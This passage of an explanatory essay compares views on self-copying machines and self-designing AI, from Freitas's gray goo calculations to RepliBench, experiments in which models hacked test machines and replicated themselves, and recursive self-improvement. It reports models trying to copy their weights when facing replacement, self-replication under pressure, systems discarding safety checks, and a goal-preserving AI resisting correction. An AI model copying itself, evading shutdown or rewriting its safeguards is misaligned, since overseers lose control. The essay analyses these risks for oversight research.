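Freitas then describes several limits on this scenario. Wind blowing at 10 metres per second would take about a month to carry the machines around the world from a single release site. Releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes, but someone would have to place them there, so the fastest versions of the scenario are attacks. Freitas also considers it highly unlikely that such machines would appear by accident, because designing a machine that can digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort. Shortages of materials can also slow the machines. Existing designs on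 paper use more sulphur than living things or rocks readily supply, which could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, although a better choice of ingredients would ease some of the shortages.

The tightest limit is waste heat. Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, so a very large population would heat its surroundings until it burned or boiled its own food. If the replicators held the Earth's average surface temperature at 27°C, by his formula they could reach that limit in under two hours, after converting only 0.001% of the mass of living things. Because of the heat, the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months. If they warmed the planet by only 4°C, which Freitas puts near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, the whole process would take about 20 months.

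These times depend heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. In Freitas's table, replicators ten times as efficient could work ten times as fast at the same temperature, cutting 20 months to two. He cites Drexler's estimate that the theoretical minimum could be as low as 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. At that level the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling water, but Freitas knew of no design that came close.

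Replicators that worked slowly enough to avoid thermal detection would need many years to consume the world's biomass, and they would have to remove it faster than it regrows. Freitas estimates that this would mean removing between 0.4% and 10% of it each year. Other kinds of surveillance might still find them. He calculates that about 1,000 cubic metres of microscopic monitors, using 10 gigawatts of power, could inspect every cell on Earth except bacteria once a year. Nobody can build such monitors, so this part of the defence is hypothetical, like the threat.

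Freitas thinks the greatest near-term risk might come from something much simpler than an omnivore. A replicator that could live only on tyre rubber and road tar wouldn't need to adapt to anything, because it would have a uniform, energy-rich food supply, and cars and aircraft would carry it from place to place.

His most worrying numbers are for airborne replicators, which would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight. A machine 550 nanometres across could copy itself in about 2,750 seconds. A population starting from one machine would block 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, again ignoring the time needed to spread. Existing instruments could detect the 1% change, which would give about three and a half hours' warning before all sunlight was blocked.

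Growth then slows sharply, because machines in the shade have no power. Freitas estimates that they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air. He proposes sweeping them up with very fine nets carried by defensive robots that cannot copy themselves. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours.

Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for an effective defence. A mailing-list reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that his battles were too simple to resemble a real arms race. The writer argued that even if Freitas were right in every detail, he would not have established a safe path to nanotechnology, because new aircraft and cheaply made nuclear weapons would arrive first. That is a fair objection to using the study as general reassurance, but the study does show that physical limits can make a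 catastrophe take months instead of two hours.

His main policy proposal was an immediate international moratorium on building "autonomous foraging replicators" out of nonbiological hardware. It would have covered machines that can feed themselves in the wild, whether or not they could evolve.

### Programs that copy themselves

Software needs only computers that will run it, not materials such as carbon or sulphur. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *More Recent Developments* notes that Robert Morris's worm of November 1988, one of the first to spread across the internet, caused widespread damage. The worm did not need to be able to redesign itself to cause that damage.

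AI agents could copy themselves in a similar way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines AI self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself, including its weights and the software it runs on, to other machines without human supervision. An agent that copies its weights exactly is a replicator with a fixed design, even if it is very capable.

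The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself, including obtaining money and computing power and keeping access to a machine. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025.

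These scores come from separate, simplified tasks, but an agent in the real world would have to complete the whole series unnoticed. If it had to get through four stages and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed only about 13% of the time. The models were also weaker at the later stages, such as setting up the replica and keeping it running. In 2025 the institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

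By May 2026, researchers had tested the whole process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed models to break into another computer and set up a working copy there. The most successful *open-weight* model (one whose weights anyone can download) did this in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. In a separate trial, a chain of copies passed through three computers in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, had a success rate of 81%, but it installed a different model's weights because it had no access to its own. Its predecessor from May 2025, Claude Opus 4, had a success rate of 6%.

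The tests used the experiment's own computers, each with one easy weakness and no other defences, so the success rates would probably be much lower against well-protected machines. The tests also measured whether models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would try on their own. Air and colleagues mention earlier experiments on whether models would try. In one, more than half of the models tested attempted to copy themselves under operational pressure. In another, some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The institute's finding of no spontaneous attempts therefore depends partly on what counts as spontaneous.

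### When a population of copies takes off

A successful copy doesn't by itself start a runaway population. Copies also disappear, because someone shuts them down or they lose access to a computer. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe this balance with a simple equation. Let q be the chance that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds, κ the average number it adds when it does, and μ the fraction of agents lost over the same period. If the agents work separately, the population N changes by

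N × (κq − μ)

per period. It grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. Suppose that a success adds one new copy on average and that Air and colleagues' 33% held outside the laboratory. The population would then grow if defenders removed less than a third of the copies in the time an attempt takes, and shrink if they removed more. The size of the population makes no difference to which of these happens.

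The number of agents does matter if they cooperate. Crawley and Tanaka replace q with a chance of success, p(N), that rises as more agents share the work. There can then be a critical population size below which the agents die out and above which they multiply. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

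In one of their examples, the population needs a 20% chance of success to replace its losses. Sixteen agents have only a 10% chance, and each doubling of their number reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4%. Although this benefit from cooperation is small, a population of more than about 463 would grow. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline and might conclude that the model was safe, even though a large enough group of identical agents would keep growing.

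The example supports only the possibility that numbers alone can be dangerous. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and chose its values for illustration. They assume that the supply of computers doesn't run out and that a larger population is no easier to detect. If either assumption is wrong, growth could slow or stop. They don't claim that any existing population is near its threshold, and they point out how little anyone has measured. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but it has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and repeating the measurements for each new generation of models.

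### One remedy for a threat that stays the same

Supporters of fixed designs can reply that defenders need to capture and study only one copy, because all the others work the same way and a remedy that stops one will stop the rest. If the threat keeps changing, a remedy may stop working.

Freitas's nets, for example, have holes 460 nanometres wide because he calculates that ultraviolet light would destroy a smaller airborne replicator before it could copy itself. The calculation assumes that a single broken chemical bond disables the machine. By his figures, a machine that could survive a hundred broken bonds might be only 350 nanometres across, small enough to pass through the nets. Defenders could measure a replicator with a fixed design and choose the right mesh, but if the replicator could become sturdier and smaller, they might have to replace every net.

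This advantage matters less the faster the copies spread. A population that doubles every hour is almost 17 million times as large after a day. If defenders spend that day studying the first specimen, they will understand the design completely, but they will have almost 17 million times as many copies to deal with. Twenty months would be ample time to study a replicator and manufacture a response, but the three and a half hours that Freitas allows for airborne replicators would not be, especially since one sweep of the atmosphere takes a day.

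Earlier detection would add only hours of warning. Existing instruments can detect airborne replicators at 1% of the mass needed to block the sun. Freitas suggests that better dust monitors might detect them at a millionth of that amount, which by his growth formula would increase the warning from three and a half hours to about 14. Defenders would still need to have their remedy ready beforehand, in this case some 88,000 tonnes of robots distributed among a million launch sites.

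Freitas thinks defenders have three advantages: they can prepare, attackers have to spend effort on copying themselves, and destroying a machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. He calculates that a defending force can keep the number of attackers steady if its mass is at least the attackers' mass multiplied by the time needed to destroy one attacker and divided by the time it takes one to copy itself. If destroying an attacker takes 10 seconds and copying takes 100, the defenders need a tenth of the attackers' mass. But if the attackers multiply in secret, stop copying and then start destroying things, he thinks only preparation remains fully effective. The "one remedy" reply is therefore convincing for threats that spread slowly and for fast ones that somebody anticipated, but weak for fast ones that nobody expected.

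AI agents add a further difficulty because they can behave in new ways without any change to their design. In the chain of copies that Air and colleagues tested, each of the three computers had a different kind of weakness, and a model with the same weights broke into all of them. Repairing one weakness everywhere would not have protected the other two computers. Each copy also ran entirely on the computer it had taken over, so there was no central transmitter to switch off, unlike in a broadcast architecture. Defenders would have to disable every copy or find something that all the copies need, such as a computer powerful enough to run the model.

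## The view that self-design is a different kind of danger

When a dangerous machine makes only exact copies of itself, defenders who study one copy learn something about all the rest. They lose this advantage if each machine can design a successor that works differently. Supporters of the third view therefore think self-design is a separate danger, even when there are few machines. They worry mostly about AI, because an AI system's design consists of code and numbers that a program can edit.

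### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Alan Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War, made an early version of this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one equivalent to "the baby Newton" for a little more money. People would educate this last machine, show it how they had built it, and then have it design a bigger and much more economical one. Good's machine would differ from von Neumann's, which follows and copies its own description, because it would also understand its description well enough to write a better one.

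The best-known version of this view is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

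The first step of this argument is sound. If people designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But the definition doesn't guarantee that later steps will be as large as the first, or that there will be many of them. In 1962 Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not. He underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. That year he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. But these wrong dates are little evidence of what would happen after someone built one.

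Research on self-copying machines led to a similar idea. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine's offspring do not inherit changes to its body. Richard Laing's automata of the 1970s copied themselves by inspecting their own bodies, so a parent could pass on changes it had acquired during its life. *More Recent Developments* credits Laing with showing, in a simple model, that evolution through this kind of inheritance, called Lamarckian evolution, is possible. Other researchers have questioned how reliably a machine could reproduce in this way. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1991), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin suggested that artificial organisms might also speed up their own evolution by modifying their own genetic material, so that a species would be changing itself deliberately. They expected artificial life that reproduces and evolves to emerge within 50 to 100 years.

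Eliezer Yudkowsky named the idea *seed AI*. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines this as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and compared a seed AI with the "child machine" that Turing proposed in 1950. A child machine would learn from its teachers with a more or less fixed architecture, whereas a seed AI could also improve its architecture. Taylor and Dorin, in *The Next Evolution*, cite Bostrom's book for the warning that a machine able to design a better version of itself could start a succession of ever more intelligent machines.

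This process is now usually called *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies apply the term whenever an AI system contributes anything to improving a model, while others reserve it for AI that works towards that goal without people.

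These definitions describe slightly different things. A seed AI rewrites itself, so its earlier version is gone unless somebody saved it. An AI that develops a separate successor leaves the old version intact, so people can compare the two or go back to the old one. The process Anthropic describes is therefore somewhat easier to supervise, at least while people control which version runs.

### How redesign differs from mutation and selection

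A line of machines can also improve through mutation and selection, as von Neumann's could. In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains why he expects deliberate redesign to be much more powerful.

One reason is that designers have foresight, which evolution lacks. Mutations are random, and natural selection acts on them only under conditions that organisms have already met. A designer can reject a bad idea before building it, or prepare for conditions that no earlier version has faced. For example, someone designing a digging machine for Mars can allow for the planet's weak gravity before any version of it has been there.

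A designer can also make many changes at once. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code. DNA has 64 three-letter "words" but uses them to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many of the words are redundant. Reassigning one of these to a new amino acid would make new kinds of protein possible. But that word already appears throughout the genome, so the change would ruin the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Programmers routinely make changes of this kind, such as renaming a function and correcting every line that uses it before running the program again.

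Drexler argued that ordinary machines are unlikely to evolve because they tolerate so few uncoordinated changes. This brittleness does very little to prevent redesign, because a designer's changes are coordinated. Engineers redesign brittle machines all the time. If a self-copying machine could do its own engineering, its owners could no longer rely on brittleness to keep the design fixed.

Finally, a system that redesigns itself can improve the process that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky contrasts this with human culture, in which knowledge has grown faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but human brains have stayed essentially the same. He calls such a process *weakly self-improving*. In a *strongly self-improving* process, the results also make the improver more intelligent, so it can find improvements it could not see before.

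Yudkowsky expects an early seed AI to be closer to an optimising compiler than to a human engineer, with its programmers doing nearly all the important work. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applies a fixed set of routines and can make no further improvements once it has used them all. Self-improvement becomes self-sustaining only if each round of improvements reveals enough new ones for the next round. He also warns that people can't infer how fast this would happen from the growth of human knowledge, because human intelligence was already powerful and stayed roughly constant as that knowledge grew.

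The contrast with evolution is also less sharp in practice than in theory. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That involves more thought than mutation, but it still depends heavily on trial and error. An AI that took over this work might have only limited foresight about its successor, which makes the third difference, that a self-designing system can improve its own ability to design, the most important one for the argument.

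### How quickly the redesigns could follow one another

People who hold this view claim that progress may speed up, that people may be unable to predict a successor from its predecessor, and that the system becomes able to rewrite its own safeguards. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that AI development gets faster as AI does more of the work, because AI works much faster than people. In a survey described in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts agreed that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 rated this a "severe and urgent" risk. The survey was small, and the experts who agreed that an explosion could happen did not necessarily expect one.

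A short calculation shows what the claim depends on. Suppose that the first redesign takes 12 months and that each later one takes a fixed fraction, q, of the time of the one before. The total time for n redesigns, in months, is

T(n) = 12 + 12q + 12q² + … + 12qⁿ⁻¹ = 12 × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

If q is less than 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total stays below 12/(1 − q) months however many redesigns there are. If q is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The table gives totals to the nearest month.

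| q | 5 redesigns | 10 redesigns | 20 redesigns | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 49 | 78 | 105 | 120 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 | 240 | none |
| 1.1 | 73 | 191 | 687 | none |

With q at 0.5, people would have two years to deal with the entire series, and three-quarters of that time would pass during the first two redesigns. With q at 0.9, they would have ten years. If each redesign were slightly harder than the last, so that q was 1.1, the twentieth would be finished after 57 years. Moderate changes in q therefore determine whether the result is an explosion or ordinary technical progress.

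Nobody knows what q would be, or whether it would stay the same from one redesign to the next. A more capable system works faster, which lowers q, but the easiest improvements usually come first, which raises it. Bostrom makes a similar point when he treats the rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve.

No value of q below 1 could hold forever, because physical limits would end the series. If q were 0.5, the tenth redesign would take about 17 hours and the twentieth about one minute. Nobody knows how to train and test a large model in a minute, and a signal needs time to cross a data centre. Yampolskiy (2015) analyses limits on computation that restrict recursive self-improvement. These limits rule out an infinite number of redesigns in a finite time, but a series that ended after five or six could still be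 dangerous.

The formula also leaves out how much each redesign achieves. If the first redesign raised some measure of ability by 10 points, and each later one raised it by half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20 points, however quickly the redesigns came. An intelligence explosion requires gains that stay large as well as quick redesigns.

### The objection that thinking is not enough

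In 2026, the computer scientist Peter Bentley argued in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that improvement also needs hardware, experiments and real-world tests. This objection applies to the whole speed argument. Faster thinking does not shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory. An AI might produce a thousand ideas for its successor in an afternoon, but somebody or something still has to train the successor, see how it behaves and find out which ideas were wrong.

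Under Amdahl's law, a general rule in computer science, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months, with 9 spent on design work and 3 on training and tests. If AI halves the design time at each new redesign but training and tests never get faster, the redesigns take 12 months, 7.5, 5.25, about 4.1 and so on, approaching 3. Here q starts at 0.625 and rises towards 1. Ten redesigns take 48 months instead of just under 24, and the total no longer has a limit as redesigns continue.

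Bentley's argument is therefore a strong objection to the idea of an explosion that finishes by a certain date, but a weaker one to the idea that progress would speed up. In the same example, the time per redesign eventually falls from a year to about three months, and ten redesigns take four years instead of ten years.

One reply is that AI may also speed up the slow parts. Researchers in China, whose work Live Science reports, see self-improvement partly as a way to deal with the rising cost of computing. If each system found ways to train its successor with less computing power, the three months in the example would shrink too. Anthropic reports that one of its models made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, but warns against expecting the same speedup in real training. Such savings may also run out, since a program with no wasted steps can't get much faster on the same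 chips.

Yudkowsky instead replies that a successful project can get more hardware. If an AI shows an important result, investors may pay for a computer cluster perhaps hundreds of times as powerful, without waiting for better chips. This is convincing for a project that starts small, but much less so for one that already uses a large share of the world's most advanced chips, because its next expansion has to wait for new factories and power stations.

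Anthropic accepts much of the objection. It mentions chip production, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible constraints, and thinks that under full recursive self-improvement the pace would depend entirely on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI found more efficient methods. It also argues that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments researchers can run and how fast. That is a good reason to think an AI without brilliant ideas could still make progress, but it also supports Bentley, because it means that experiments matter most.

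Some of the slow steps are safety checks. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once AI was producing more code, and the company now has its Claude model check proposed changes for defects before they go into its codebase. If one of the three fixed months in the example is for people to examine the new system before it goes into use, dropping that month would eventually shorten each redesign by a third. Competing developers will be tempted to drop it, so the physical bottlenecks that slow the series down may increase the pressure to cut human checks.

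### Predicting the successor from the predecessor

Even a slow series of redesigns could produce systems that people do not understand. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought his theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He made no such claim about later machines. Ultraintelligent machines would design those, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

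The reasoning is that anyone who could predict exactly what a better designer would come up with could have come up with it themselves. That is true of the details of a design, but people can often predict its results without knowing the details. A passenger who couldn't design an aircraft can still expect one from a competent manufacturer to fly, because she relies on the manufacturer's aims and on other people's tests. The worry about self-design is strongest when people are unsure of the designing system's aims and cannot test its product thoroughly.

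People have trouble predicting even the AI systems they design themselves, since nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will act in every situation. Self-design makes prediction harder because evidence about one version is weaker evidence about the next. People have to repeat the tests for every version and may have to invent new ones for abilities the old version lacked. If q is 0.5, they will also have less time for each version, and the fifth redesign would take about three weeks.

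Small errors could also accumulate. Suppose each redesign has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody notices and no later version corrects. The chance of at least one such flaw is 18% after 20 redesigns and 63% after 100. Anthropic says that its models today occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and that this could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

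The calculation's weakest assumption is that the flaws go uncorrected. Correcting errors was enough to stop the decay in Kabamba and colleagues' robot-arm simulation. An AI system might be better than its developers at finding flaws in its successor. Anthropic thinks models might solve safety problems that people have not, or be wise enough to stop development if they can't solve them. It also thinks people might be unable to build the tools they'd need to tell which of these outcomes they were heading for.

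Yampolskiy proposes an "RSI Convergence Theory" to predict the general behaviour of recursively self-improving systems. If different systems tended towards similar behaviour, people could know something about a distant successor without following every step that led to it, though this would help only if the shared behaviour were acceptable.

### Safeguards that the system can rewrite

If a safeguard is part of a system's design description and the system can edit that description, then it can edit the safeguard. A mediocre program with the right file permissions could do this, so the claim about safeguards doesn't depend on a very intelligent machine or a fast series of redesigns.

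The checksum that Freitas and Merkle mention, for example, works well against accidents, because a random mutation will almost certainly give the wrong number and block copying. But a system that is deliberately revising its description can calculate the new number and store it in place of the old one. It can also change a counter that limits how many copies a machine may make, or a list of actions that an AI agent must not take, because all of these safeguards were designed to catch mistakes or to direct a machine that does not alter them.

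A self-designing system may remove a safeguard without any hostile aim. If it keeps whichever version of itself scores best on a test, and a safety check takes time without raising the score, it will keep a version without the check. How serious this problem is depends partly on whether the test measures safety as well as performance. Experiments with self-rewriting programs have started to show what happens to safeguards in practice.

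Some people think a sufficiently capable system would protect its own safeguards. An entry on seed AI at the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that such a system will remain safe indefinitely if its first version has a friendly goal and is good enough at predicting the effects of its changes. It would reject any change it expected to alter its goal, because that would be a bad outcome by the standards of its current goal. In the same way, someone who cares about her children would refuse a drug she expected to make her stop caring.

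Good had noticed something similar in 1962, though he saw it as an obstacle to progress. He thought a "selfish" machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

The argument has two serious weaknesses. First, it assumes that the system can accurately predict its successor's goal, which may be as hard for the system as it is for people. Second, it applies to bad goals as well as friendly ones. If developers made a small mistake in the first version's goal, the same reasoning implies that the system would try to preserve the mistake and would have a reason to resist correction. People would therefore have to get the goal right in the first version, without the chance to revise it later.

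The more reliable answer is to keep safeguards where the system can't edit them, just as a broadcast architecture keeps the plans away from the constructors. Operators can store the weights on a computer that the system has no permission to change, or have separate software cut off its internet access. The claim that safeguards become rewritable is too strong if it covers these as well, because self-design gives a system control only over what it can edit.

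Outside safeguards are harder to maintain when a system builds a whole successor, because someone has to set up the same restrictions around the successor and check that they still work against its new abilities. Operators could refuse to run the successor until it has passed their tests. That gives them real control as long as the AI didn't write, and can't change, the software that enforces the refusal. At a company like Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, keeping that software separate would take deliberate effort.

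## The view that the difference is one of degree

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people supervise its work, so neither "people design the next Claude" nor "Claude designs its own successor" describes the arrangement well. People who hold the fourth view think almost every real system is like this, because everything that copies itself relies on its surroundings and every designer relies on tools. They see "it designs itself" and "people built it with help" as two ends of a scale.

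On this view, AI development has been somewhere between fixed design and self-design for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes this point in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay published by Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee uses the term "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input into its own production. The employee wants people to keep practical control of AI development, but worries that fear of runaway self-improvement is leading to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness.

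### How much help a copying machine needs

Konrad Zuse's 1967 article on self-reproducing machines used the word *Rahmen*, German for "frame", for everything a machine needs from outside itself to work. According to *More Recent Developments*, the Rahmen can include raw materials, energy, information, ready-made parts and tools, and whatever is needed to accommodate the machine's output. Zuse graded a machine's autonomy by how complex a Rahmen it needs. A RepRap printer needs a complex one, with electricity, plastic, steel rods, chips, design files and a person to assemble the kit. A lunar factory that needed only soil and sunlight would still have a Rahmen, though a much simpler one.

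Zuse thought designers could simplify the Rahmen by standardising parts, so that the surroundings had to supply fewer kinds of part. Will Langford and colleagues proposed something similar in 2017, with a set of thirteen basic part types. Zuse also started to build an automatic assembly machine, the SRS72, as a first step towards a self-reproducing system, but he gave it up in 1974, apparently without getting it to work.

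Tim Taylor drew a related distinction in his 1999 doctoral thesis, which Freitas and Merkle summarise. In *auto-reproduction*, a thing reproduces solely because physical laws act on it. In *assisted reproduction*, it also needs other machinery. Taylor classed DNA as assisted because enzymes have to unwind the double helix and assemble the copy. He classed a whole cell as an auto-reproducer, as long as it has energy and raw materials, because it contains those enzymes. The chemistry is the same in both cases, and the classification changes only because the enzymes now count as part of the thing that reproduces.

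Taylor treated this as a choice between two categories. Freitas and Merkle reply that allowing for different amounts of assistance would turn it into a continuous scale. For example, some of the programs that evolved in Tierra were small parasites that had only part of what they needed to reproduce and used the copying code of neighbouring programs for the rest.

Taylor also thought that how much help something needs is generally independent of how freely it can vary. DNA needs a lot of help, but the enzymes will copy any sequence, so it can vary without limit. A machine could therefore be far from self-sufficient and still evolve easily. By contrast, the self-reproducing spacecraft that the physicist Frank Tipler imagined in 1980 would live off the resources of distant solar systems but receive designs for the latest devices by radio from home. Freitas and Merkle suggest measuring how freely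 a reproducer can vary by the proportion of all possible mutations that produce a different reproducer that still works.

The simplest measure of a machine's self-sufficiency is the share of its own parts that it makes, such as the 70% that the RepRap project reports. This share depends heavily on how people count the parts. Suppose a printer has 100 parts and makes 70 of them, while its owner buys the other 30. If a supplier joined the 30 bought parts into one module, the printer would make 70 of its 71 parts, or about 99%, without being any better at copying itself. A useful measure has to account for how much work went into the bought parts. The share of a company's code that AI writes has the same problem, because a thousand routine lines may matter less than one decision about what to build.

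Self-sufficiency would be a poor measure of danger, even if it could be measured well. A computer worm needs an extremely complex Rahmen, including computers, an operating system, a network and a supply of electricity. By Zuse's standard it has very little autonomy, but it can spread widely because people have already built that Rahmen worldwide. As with the two nanofactories, the risk depends more on whether a machine can find what it needs than on how self-sufficient it is.

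### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint of 10 September 2026, ranks AI systems by how much of their own improvement they control. It is by Duan and 34 co-authors, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers has not improved itself in this sense.

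The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes what the AI does at each level. The examples below use a hypothetical coding model that often makes mistakes with dates.

1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed. Engineers notice the mistakes and write a retraining plan, and the model runs it.
2. The AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. The model notices the mistakes in its test results and chooses extra training over a new tool.
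3. The AI decides what to learn next. The model picks or writes the practice problems.
4. The AI decides how to adapt after deployment. The model finds that its users write dates in a format it has never met, and adjusts.
5. The AI can redesign the improvement process itself. The model works out that its way of choosing practice problems is wasteful, and replaces it.

At Level 1, people make the decisions and the AI supplies labour. At Level 2, people still choose what it learns from, and up to Level 4 they determine the overall method of improvement. Even at Level 5, as the preprint defines it, people can set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. Level 5 therefore covers both a closely supervised system and one that nobody supervises.

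A high level doesn't mean large improvements, either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, which concerns who selects and carries out revisions, from effectiveness, which concerns what the revisions achieve. A system could replace its entire method of improvement with a worse one. Duan and colleagues classified 491 existing papers and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. If reaching Level 5 were dangerous in itself, those 29 or so papers would already describe dangerous systems. According to The Rundown AI, sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem.

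The levels also don't depend on whether a model's weights can change. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a system that improves material outside a frozen model, and places that system at the first three of the five levels.

Supporters of the third view could argue that the last step on this scale is still a difference in kind. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a change that a system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a robot that gets better at its work through a fixed method of adapting and one that changes the method. The ability to change how it improves is what makes self-design most different from mutation and selection, so it is a sensible place to look for a boundary.

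A boundary between systems that change how they produce improvements and systems that don't would be correct, but it would group trivial changes with momentous ones. An agent that rewords the prompt it uses to suggest edits would fall on the same side as an AI that invents a new way to train its successor, because both have changed how they produce the next improvement. To find out whether such a change matters, *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends comparing the old and new methods with the same starting system, the same experience and the same budget. That comparison gives an amount of improvement rather than a yes or no.

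### Who makes which decisions

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen across an arrangement of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, not just in one AI rewriting itself. Anyone who calls such an arrangement autonomous therefore has to specify how much people are involved, and where. The table below does this for five systems. Its distinctions come from the sources, but none of the sources makes this comparison.

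| System | Who holds the description? | Who proposes changes? | Who tests them? | Who accepts them? | Who sets the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printer that makes some of its own parts | People, as computer files | People | People | People | People |
| Worm that makes exact copies of itself | Every copy | Nobody after release | Nobody | Nobody | Its author, before release |
| Deployed model with frozen weights | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights | The developer's staff, for the next version | The developer's staff | The developer's staff | The developer in general, users for each task |
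| Agent that edits its own scaffold | The agent for the scaffold, people for the weights | The agent | An automatic test that people chose | A rule that people wrote, such as keeping the best score | People, through their choice of test |
| Laboratory where a model does much of the research on its successor | The company | The model and the staff | The model and the staff | The staff, at least for important changes | The staff |

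The printer and the worm both have fixed designs, but people make every decision about the printer and none about the worm once it is loose. A single scale from "people built it" to "it designs itself" has no good place for the worm, which is far from human control but designs nothing, so the fourth view needs several scales.

The agent and the laboratory are also hard to rank, because comparing who decides leaves out how much the decision matters. The agent is more independent than the laboratory's model because its changes take effect without a person looking at them. But the agent might be a student's project that gets slightly better at a programming test, while the laboratory might be building the most capable model in the world.

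The entries for the laboratory hide a lot of variation within one organisation. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an AI model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked on eleven tasks in the team's own research and development. Two tasks, running experiments and deploying the model, were at Level 4, where AI plans and carries out work on its own within aims that people set. Seven were at Level 3, where AI manages routine work but needs human approval for consequential decisions. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm were only at Level 2, where AI follows a procedure that people have specified. These are one team's ratings of its own work, but they suggest that AI takes over running experiments well before it takes over coming up with the ideas. Der Spiegel (2026) similarly reports that people still decide which part of the code the AI should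 improve.

The *ZGCM-1* scale also has five levels, but its top level requires the AI to choose research objectives. Duan and colleagues' top level requires the AI to be able to redesign the improvement process, and people may still set the objectives. The same system could be at Level 5 on one scale and Level 4 on the other, so a law or company policy that mentioned "Level 5" would have to specify which scale it meant.

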